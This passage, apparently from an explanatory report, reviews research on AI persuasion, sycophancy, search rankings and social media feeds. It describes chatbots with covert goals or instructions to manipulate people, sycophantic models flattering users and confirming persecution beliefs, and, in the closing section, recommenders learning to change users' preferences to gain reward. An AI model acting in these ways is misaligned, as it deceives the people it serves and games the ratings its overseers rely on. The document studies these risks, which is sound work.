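In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. This is good evidence that the AI changed what people did as well as what they said. But an unexpected £1 is easy to give away, and the fundraisers could communicate only by text.

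Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that could easily have been zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the small lasting effect on opinions shows that participants hadn't merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since an effect produced that way would be unlikely to last for months.

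### Assistants with hidden aims

The political chatbots openly argued for a position. An assistant with a hidden aim may be more dangerous because the user thinks it is trying to help.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did far more than the person needed. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One group had a neutral assistant, another had one that secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third had one that did the same but was also given a list of psychological tactics.

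In the financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with either of the manipulative assistants, compared with 28% (36% in the study's abstract) with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The list of tactics did not detectably increase these rates. In the financial scenarios, 87% of the people whose assistant had a hidden aim but no list of tactics called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

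These differences probably overstate how far the hidden aims pushed people, because the neutral assistant gave useful advice. It led people to switch to the best option in 32% of financial decisions, compared with about 5% for the two manipulative assistants. Part of the gap therefore comes from help that their users did not receive. A comparison group with no assistant would have separated the effect of this help from the effect of the manipulation. Participants also had no money at stake.

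The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues was much larger, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. People gave an initial view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and then a randomly chosen third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. The researchers also instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

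The table shows how many people who initially leaned the other way ended up on the promoted side, calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | After one-sided cards | After AI with a covert goal | After AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Because the cards also took a side, these comparisons show how much conversation added to the effect of one-sided reading. It added a great deal for investments, but for health supplements, the AI with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. Participants found this AI repetitive and poorly informed about health, possibly because of the model's built-in safeguards, and the health cards were also unusually persuasive. Responses in India often differed from those in the UK and US, so a company that tested its model only on British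 voters would learn little about its influence on Indian patients.

Telling the AI to manipulate people changed its behaviour far more than it changed the results. On public policy, 30% of its replies contained at least one manipulative technique with those instructions, compared with 9% without them, yet people changed sides about equally often. People changed their minds less when the AI appealed to fear and guilt. That doesn't prove that these appeals backfire, because the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. An AI judge counted the manipulative techniques, and it matched human judgment only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples.

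After choosing an investment strategy, some participants could also stake a small bonus on it. Of those who had talked to the AI, 60% to 62% did, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. People staked the bonus on their own strategy whichever fund it favoured, so this measures their confidence more than their obedience to the AI.

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments could have caused some of the changes. Their results and Sabour's both suggest that an assistant's hidden aim produces most of the influence, and that manipulative techniques add little. If so, a regulator who scans chatbot conversations for guilt trips and false deadlines would miss much of the influence, including cases where a polite assistant mentions only the advantages of one fund.

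There is less evidence on whether the effects of manipulation last. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) followed 120 volunteers for a week and reported persistent effects, especially when an AI had invoked expert authority. They measured these effects with their own indices, which combine compliance with trust and emotion. Every volunteer saw both manipulative and neutral replies. After a week, appeals to authority scored 0.61 on persistence, but neutral replies also scored 0.32, so it isn't clear what had persisted.

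### Writing assistants with opinions

An AI can also change people's views when nobody set out to persuade them. Writing assistants, for example, suggest ways to finish a sentence, and some of those endings favour one side. The loan officer may start a memo with "The applicant's income" and accept the suggestion "is too unstable to support further borrowing" because it saves typing.

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. These people more often argued for the assistant's side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. The assistant offered a few words at a time and never presented a case that they could consider and reject.

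The researchers set the assistant's lean deliberately. But models can also have consistent leans that nobody chose, as the Greenfields agent did when it had no assigned position. Millions of people may then receive suggestions that lean the same way on questions the models' developers never considered.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine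 wish to understand the relationship.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This selection set the human rate at zero and meant the models could err only by being too kind, but 51% is still a large share.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Half, chosen at random, talked to a sycophantic AI, and the rest talked to one that was readier to disagree. On a seven-point scale, the people with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. In an earlier version of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic AI was less likely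 to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiment can't separate how much the sycophantic AI raised people's confidence from how much the other AI lowered it. It measured intentions right after one conversation and didn't check whether anyone apologised. Some participants may also have been right to stand firm. But a person's view of their own quarrel shouldn't depend this much on which AI they talked to.

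Participants trusted the sycophantic AI more than the franker one, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. They also rated both kinds as equally objective, according to Stanford University. The preference for sycophantic AI gives companies a commercial reason to keep sycophancy, and systems trained on user ratings may learn it. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and the label made no detectable difference to the reply's effect on their judgment.

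Sycophancy is a particular problem for a reviewer because the flip test would not detect it. A sycophantic AI has no lean of its own. If the loan officer wants to refuse the baker and asks whether that is sensible, the AI agrees, and it would have agreed just as readily with an approval. The officer's decision doesn't depend on the AI's lean, but the officer may stop responding to evidence because they feel that someone has checked the decision.

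### Real conversations that weakened users' judgment

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

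In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it made firm moral judgments about people after hearing only one side, or wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which fits what Cheng's participants said about sycophantic advice.

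A rate of one in a thousand is low for a single conversation, but it can still mean many cases on a service with hundreds of millions of users. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in two thousand would mean 50,000 severe cases daily. However, the method could only identify conversations that had the potential to weaken someone's judgment. Researchers would need to follow the users afterwards to find out whether they did.

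### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI, but people might become better at resisting bad advice once they learn how reliable their assistant is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

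When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38% of the time. The study found no reliable difference between those two figures, and participants couldn't tell the two AIs apart by talking to them.

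The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to rely on. A loan officer who knows the business would probably resist better. But the result fits the evidence that reviewers need feedback to learn when to override a machine, and a bank often can't provide it. In a further experiment, where participants got feedback, they trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% compared with 65%). Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

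*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports that a supposed AI that gave reasons swayed people's moral judgments about as much as a human group did, and that it swayed them less when it gave no reasons. The study tested 165 people in Russia on dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six other people, who were secretly following a script and all gave an answer that went against common moral norms. Four of the six spoke before the participant did. Other participants heard the same answer from a recorded robotic voice that they thought was an AI. For some of them, the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

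Their measure makes that ranking hard to trust. It counts answers close to those of an uninfluenced control group as conformity, even though the AI and the six humans argued against those answers. Comparing participants' spoken answers with their written ones is simpler and more informative. Among those on the video call, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3% among those who had heard the AI give reasons. Participants on the call seem to have often agreed with the humans out of politeness. Nobody felt a need to be polite to the AI, so any agreement with it was more likely to be sincere.

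### How easily are people led?

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that even the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move the average person about 16 points out of 100, so these experiments don't show that a chatbot can make anyone believe anything. The participants were also paid volunteers, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation might respond differently or leave it early. The political conversations of 2026 lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most people would spend discussing rail ownership with a chatbot in their own time. Some of the participants' attention was voluntary, though, since people in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average.

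The success of factual arguments is also partly good news, because a person who changes their mind after learning something true and relevant is responding to evidence, as independent judgment requires. But the AI selects the facts, as the bank's software does when it recommends a refusal, and the political chatbots gave each participant only one side. A resident who could be persuaded by ten true reasons to close the high street, or by ten true reasons to keep it open, will end up with whichever view the AI favours.

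Some of these findings apply better to current models than others. The newest models in the experiments include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their developers have since released stronger systems. AI can very probably still out-argue skilled people in text, because its advantage came from producing information quickly and newer models haven't lost that ability. The loss of accuracy that accompanied persuasion is less certain to persist. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so AI can be persuasive without being inaccurate. The sycophancy rates come from models of the GPT-4o generation and may be out of date, since developers can train models to flatter less. The effect of flattery on people should change more slowly, because it depends more on the reader than on the model.

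The strongest reason not to panic about elections is that changes in opinion fade. An opinion that shifts by 13 points in January and has almost shifted back by October will affect few votes in November, unless the conversations continue. Fading does much less to protect someone whose case is under review. The loan officer decides within ten minutes of reading the recommendation, so it doesn't help the baker if the officer's view of seasonal businesses returns to normal in the spring.

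Reviewers may also be easier to influence than voters. The people in the political experiments often already had views on the issues, whereas many of the Greenfields analysts had probably never considered whether to measure yield by hectare or by cost. A difficult loan file is more like the analysts' task, because the loan officer has no long-held opinion about the bakery that is applying.

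## How feeds, rankings and search results influence people

Recommender systems select and order items for a user, as search engines, social media feeds and online shops do. They can influence people without giving reasons, whereas a chatbot influences people by giving them. The bank's software would be a recommender system if it only sorted the loan officer's files each morning. If it put seasonal businesses last, the officer would reach the baker's file at ten to five and have little patience left for it, even though the software had made no recommendation.

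### From a predicted reaction to a choice

A ranking system starts with the items it could show, which may be thousands of posts or products. It predicts how the user will react to each one, such as the chance of a click or the number of minutes they will watch, and turns these predictions into a score. It lists the items from highest score to lowest, and the user chooses from those they see before they stop scrolling. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), social media platforms rank posts largely by the views, clicks, watch time and other engagement they expect. If insulting posts get more comments, the system will rank them higher without having to evaluate what they say.

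Suppose the baker searches an online shop for ovens and sees five that are equally good. Of every 100 bakers who buy one, 40 choose the first oven on the list, 25 the second, 15 the third, 12 the fourth and 8 the fifth. The shop then moves oven E from fifth place to first and changes nothing else.

| Oven | Place before | Buyers before | Place after | Buyers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 40 | 2nd | 25 |
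| B | 2nd | 25 | 3rd | 15 |
| C | 3rd | 15 | 4th | 12 |
| D | 4th | 12 | 5th | 8 |
| E | 5th | 8 | 1st | 40 |

Oven E now sells five times as many units as before, though its price and quality haven't changed and every baker could scroll down. The move would also help a worse oven. If bakers who noticed E were only half as likely to buy it as any other oven, its share would still rise from about 4% (4 of every 96 sales) to 25% (20 of every 80).

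In real searches, people also click more on results near the top of the list. In an international study cited in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), the first three results received 62.3% of clicks in February 2017. Some of this preference is justified, because search engines try to put the best results first. But when Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) ordered results by viewpoint instead of quality in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, roughly 55% of people still opened the first result, compared with about 15% for the sixth and those below it.

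### Search rankings and undecided voters

In the best-known experiments on search rankings, reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson tested 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They found that biased rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more. They could also disguise the bias so that nobody showed any awareness of it.

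The 2017 study repeated one of these experiments with David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for UK prime minister in 2015. Everyone had up to 15 minutes to open the same 30 real web pages. One group saw pages favouring Cameron first, another saw pages favouring Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate. The number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment.

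These percentages measure growth in the number of supporters, not the share of people who changed sides. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) gives the underlying counts for an experiment on whether AI is useful or dangerous. Before searching, 124 of the 246 people with biased rankings held the view their ranking favoured. Afterwards 155 (63%) did, an increase of 25% in supporters but only about 13 percentage points. Since the two opposite rankings went to groups of about the same size, 63% agreement implies that the ranking's lean had an influence of about 26 points, far below the 72 points in the Greenfields trial. That is still a large effect for 15 minutes with a search engine. Similar experiments on fracking and on whether people are born gay increased the number of supporters by 30.9% and 17.8%.

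The conditions favoured a large effect. Epstein and Li admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. Participants had no other source of information, whereas real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other candidate. They also had only one fixed query, and the first pages of results were consistently one-sided.

In the 2017 study, a banner warning people about the bias in the search results reduced the shift to 22.1%. But people who noticed the bias without a warning shifted more than those who didn't notice it. Perhaps they thought a search engine would list so many pages in favour of one candidate only if that candidate were better.

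Draws and colleagues investigated why rankings have this effect. Each of their 364 participants saw ten results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist, with five on each side. Only the order varied. In the main analysis, people changed their views by similar amounts whether the order was nearly balanced or put all five results from one side on top. But this analysis measured only how far views moved, not in which direction, so it could not detect a difference between two rankings that shifted views equally in opposite directions.

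The researchers also compared the direction in which attitudes moved, though they had not planned to. Attitudes moved an average of 0.50 points towards support when the supporting results came first, and 0.17 points away from it when the opposing results came first. Of the pages people opened, 74% were supportive in the first case and 32% in the second. Among the 77 people who happened to open equal numbers from each side, the order made no detectable difference. Rankings therefore seem to work mainly by affecting what people read, rather than by making the top result more convincing. The order might have little effect on someone who read all ten pages, but participants opened 2.3 on average.

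### One answer above the links

Search engines now often write an answer as well as rank pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An AI-written summary appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Summaries appeared less often for politically sensitive topics.

People click on fewer search results when they see an AI summary. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a study in which Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits, according to *Answer Bubbles* (2026). The summary may not cause the whole difference, because someone who asks a simple question, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, will probably get a summary but wouldn't have read much anyway.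 *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans, also linked summaries to fewer clicks. It found that summaries appear more often for longer queries and for queries that begin with a question word.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages about debated health issues. The pages had a summary that stressed benefits, a summary that stressed harms, or no summary. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward the side it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). The summary about harms also reduced support for related policies and people's intention to act, while the effects of the summary about benefits on these outcomes could have been chance. Summaries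 at the top of the page influenced attitudes slightly more than those in the middle. The researchers measured these effects immediately after people saw the page, so the experiment did not test whether they last.

An AI summary combines selection with persuasion, since it chooses the sources and also draws a conclusion from them. *The Rise of AI Search* compared the content of 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, and found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results for every category of information. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI and traditional search also cite substantially different sources. Hardly any users follow the citations in AI answers, yet even incorrect citations increase trust in those answers, according to an experiment described in *The Rise of AI Search*. Citations therefore seem to reassure most users more than they help them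 check the answers.

### Experiments on social media feeds

In the largest experiments, changing social media feeds had smaller political effects than many people expected. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of consenting users for three months. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

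In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced how much 23,377 people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources made up 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. One possible reason is that politics made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw on Facebook.

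Later experiments targeted the content of posts more precisely. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports one run on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

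People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States, which makes the changes sound bigger than they do in degrees. Both estimates were only just statistically significant. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but this effect was not detectable after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

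Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. For example, one ranking moved constructive posts up, and another added news from a range of reliable sources. Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also scrolled on their phones were less exposed to the new rankings.

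These results are more compatible with the Meta experiments than they first appear. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but Stray and colleagues found an effect less than a quarter of that size. The Meta experiments are good evidence against the claim that Facebook's ranking was driving Americans apart within a few months. They can't rule out a small effect, which might matter if it reached hundreds of millions of people for years.

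### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A feed might also affect someone even after they switch off the ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in 2023 with 4,965 American users. About a quarter had been using X's chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The rest had been using the algorithmic feed, which ranks posts and adds some from other accounts. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks.

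People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. But people who moved the other way did not become more liberal. Neither move changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

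The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer from news organisations. People new to it started following conservative activists. Users follow an account until they remove it, so someone who switches the algorithm off still sees posts from accounts it introduced. This would also explain why switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram seemed to change so little. It suggests a limit to rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users choose a feed that isn't based on profiling (Fabbri, 2026, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*).

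A competing explanation is that people who had opted out of the algorithm may differ from those who kept it, since they had chosen their original feeds themselves. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The direction of the effect is also specific to X in 2023, since a different platform, or X under a new owner, could favour other content.

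### Ratings and taste

Political opinions are partly beliefs, so they can change without a change in what people want. Experiments on films and music come closer to measuring taste. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate films they had already rated once. The site showed a predicted rating beside some of the films, and the researchers had raised or lowered that prediction by one star. The users' new ratings moved towards the altered predictions.

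In 2018, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found a similar effect on how much people would pay for songs. They showed people songs with star ratings that were actually random, and people offered more for songs with more stars.

In a 2008 study, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested how popularity rankings affect a whole market. More than 12,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. The researchers later reversed the popularity chart, so that the least downloaded song appeared most popular. Most songs then did better or worse in line with their false position. The best songs eventually recovered, which suggests that listeners hadn't lost their own taste, although they chose much of what they tried by its place on the chart.

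The displayed ratings in these experiments may have changed people's answers without changing how much they liked something. Few people know whether they enjoyed a film at 3.5 stars or 4, or whether a song is worth 60 cents or 90, so they may use the displayed number as an anchor, as the loan officer does with a predicted chance of default. To show a change in taste, researchers would have to find that people still enjoyed the song more a month later, when no rating was displayed.

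### Telling exposure from preference

Clicks are poor evidence of what people want, even when a platform has records of billions of them. The chance that someone clicks on an item is the chance that they see it multiplied by the chance that they click once they have seen it. Only the second part depends on their preferences, and even that can change with the other items on the page. In the oven example, E's sales rose from 8 to 40 without anybody changing their mind about the ovens. A shop that measured appeal by sales would conclude that bakers had come to like oven E more, and would keep it at the top.

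In Nyhan's Facebook experiment, people who were shown fewer posts from like-minded sources gave those posts fewer likes, comments and other reactions in total, but reacted to a larger share of the ones they saw. Suppose someone used to see 54 like-minded posts a day and react to 5% of them, and now sees 36 and reacts to 6%. Their reactions fall from 2.7 a day to about 2.2. Neither the lower total nor the higher rate shows that they like their own side more or less than before, because they see fewer posts and the ones that remained may have been the better ones.

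Behaviour can also change when what people see and what they prefer stay the same. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let people take either two boxes or only box B. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants were told that an AI had predicted their choice and had put the $3 in box B only if it expected them to leave box A. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41% took only box B, compared with 26% of people who were told that a random wheel had decided the contents. People in the AI group presumably still preferred more money to less, but reasoned differently about how to get it.

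In another experiment, participants played five rounds. The supposed AI predicted "both boxes" every time for one group and "only box B" every time for the other. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 59% over the rounds because people adapted to it. Someone looking only at the accuracy figures might think that the system was learning what people wanted, when it was not learning anything. (Whether a system that does learn could come to change people's tastes because that makes them easier to predict or please is a separate problem.)

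A better design would vary what people see and then test everyone on the same choices. Researchers could randomly assign 2,000 people to a music service that recommends mostly jazz or one that recommends mostly folk. After three months, they would stop the recommendations and wait another month. They would then give everyone real money to spend on the same 40 unfamiliar songs, half jazz and half folk, shown in random order without ratings. If the jazz group bought more jazz than the folk group, the difference could not be due to the songs on offer, since both groups had the same selection.

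Even then, a person who buys more jazz after three months may have acquired a new taste or discovered that they would have liked jazz all along. Letting the folk group hear plenty of jazz before the test would help, because any remaining difference between the groups would be harder to attribute to unfamiliarity.

Gauthier and colleagues came closest to this design. They assigned feeds at random and then compared what both groups would see in a chronological feed, where X's ranking could not affect the result directly. The share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm. The algorithm had therefore changed which accounts people followed, and this still affected what they would see without the ranking. But people can only follow accounts they have come across, and the two groups had come across different ones.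 The new users of the algorithm may have become more interested in conservative activists, or they may have found activists they would always have followed if they had known about them.

None of the other experiments shows whether an effect lasts long after the exposure ends. Piccardi and colleagues asked everyone the same question outside the feed, but only a day after the experiment ended. Stray and colleagues followed people for months, but asked the final questions while the new rankings were still running. The ratings experiments used the same items for everyone, but measured the effect almost immediately.

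There is therefore strong evidence that ranking affects what people click, read and follow, and reasonable evidence that it can change some opinions and ratings, at least briefly. No experiment described here shows that a feed or a search engine has lastingly changed what people want. That could be because such changes are rare, or because they take longer than any of these experiments ran. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary of the X study, the second explanation may apply to political identity, which may need much longer than a few weeks to shift.

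If a bank sorts its loan officers' files, it can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the sorting has changed the officers' judgment. An officer who refuses more seasonal businesses after a year may have become more cautious, or may have been reading those files last and in a hurry. The bank could learn more by sorting files differently at two randomly chosen sets of branches, then giving all the officers the same 20 applications when they aren't rushed.

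## How a system trained on human feedback can learn to change preferences

The experiments on feeds did not establish that ranking lastingly changes what people want, but the way developers train some systems is still a reason to worry that they will do this. Many systems learn from people's reactions. A video site may reward its recommender for watch time, and a chatbot company may reward its model for thumbs-up ratings. Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score. A system can raise its score by working out more accurately what people like, or by changing people so they are easier to please, and the score doesn't show which it has done.

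Suppose the bank retrains its software every month to make recommendations that loan officers accept. Officers who judge each file on its merits accept 80% of them, because they sometimes notice things that the software missed. Officers who refuse every seasonal business accept 95%, because the software can match their decisions on those files by always recommending refusal. If a year of strict recommendations leads the first group to refuse every seasonal business too, their acceptance rate rises by 15 points. The managers see an improvement and keep the new version, although nobody at the bank intended to change what its officers care about.

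The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from mathematical models and simulated users, and the main demonstrations date from before 2025.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A news site that predicts clicks could do this by changing its readers' interests, or by publishing inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away and leave a more predictable audience. Such changes aren't always bad. A good collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen.

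Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A recommender that learns only from the next click has no obvious way to benefit from changing a reader over several months. They worried that a routine change to the training method could make the algorithm start acting on the incentive, even if the developers never changed the goal.

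The researchers tested this with a simple repeated game in which an algorithm either cooperated or defected each round. Defecting earned half a point more in that round, but cooperating added a full point to the next. The researchers set the algorithm to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it did.

They then added a method that trains many copies of an algorithm side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the algorithms often learned to cooperate. Copies that had cooperated in the previous round had an extra point when scores were compared, so they were more likely to survive. The method therefore favored actions with later benefits, although each copy's own learning rule ignored the future.

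The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic. The selection method made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real readers' interests drift. The simulation does show that two training methods with the same goal can differ in how much they exploit the fact that people's preferences can change.

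As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each algorithm between separate copies of the environment, so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender that plans ahead because it is trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. They call it "user tampering" when such a system influences a user's opinions to get more engagement later. To detect tampering, we can compare what the system learned with what it would have learned if recommendations could not affect preferences. If its recommendations would ever differ, it is exploiting its influence. This comparison requires a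 simulation, because nobody can make a real user's preferences immune to recommendations.

Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each right-wing article polarised this user further, which raised the chance of clicking later left-wing articles, up to a maximum of 75%.

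The recommender first identified the user's political leaning. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before returning to left-wing ones. It learned to tamper with all five types of user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows how this detour can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles with a 40% click rate get 12 clicks on average. Suppose showing eight right-wing articles first is enough to raise the rate to 75%. Those eight get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The recommender loses about two clicks early on and gains nearly eight later.

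The result depends on the assumption that reading articles that oppose their views polarises people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on studies of social media but simplified it heavily, and a real reader might get bored or be persuaded instead. Their simulation does show that a standard learning algorithm can learn to change people's preferences without being programmed to, if doing so increases its reward.

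One proposed fix is to model the user's tastes at the start and reward the recommender for satisfying those. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user later becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender, the system will keep recommending content based on their original tastes.

### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this difficulty into a general model. The usual model of a system that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. The system tries to maximise its total reward, and the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a person who does change:

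- *s* is the state of the world, such as the videos a site has available.
- *a* is the system's action, such as showing one of them.
- *θ* (theta) is the person's state of mind, including any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they rate things.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that the world and the person will next be in states *s*′ and *θ*′, given their present states and the action.
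- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward that the person would give this step while in state of mind *θ*.

The same action can now have several ratings, one for each state of mind the person could be in. The instruction to "maximise the reward" is therefore incomplete until somebody decides which of these ratings count.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original values at the next step. The two versions of Bob rate the actions like this:

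| Action | Bob's original values | Bob's changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because the original Bob hates it, and every later one scores 100. Over *n* steps, influencing him at every step scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), or 100*n* − 200, while doing nothing scores 10*n*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence scores higher from three steps onwards. Over ten steps, influence scores 800 and doing nothing scores 100.

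The original Bob would score those ten steps of influence at −1,000. His objection barely affects the total because the system counts it only once, before he changes.

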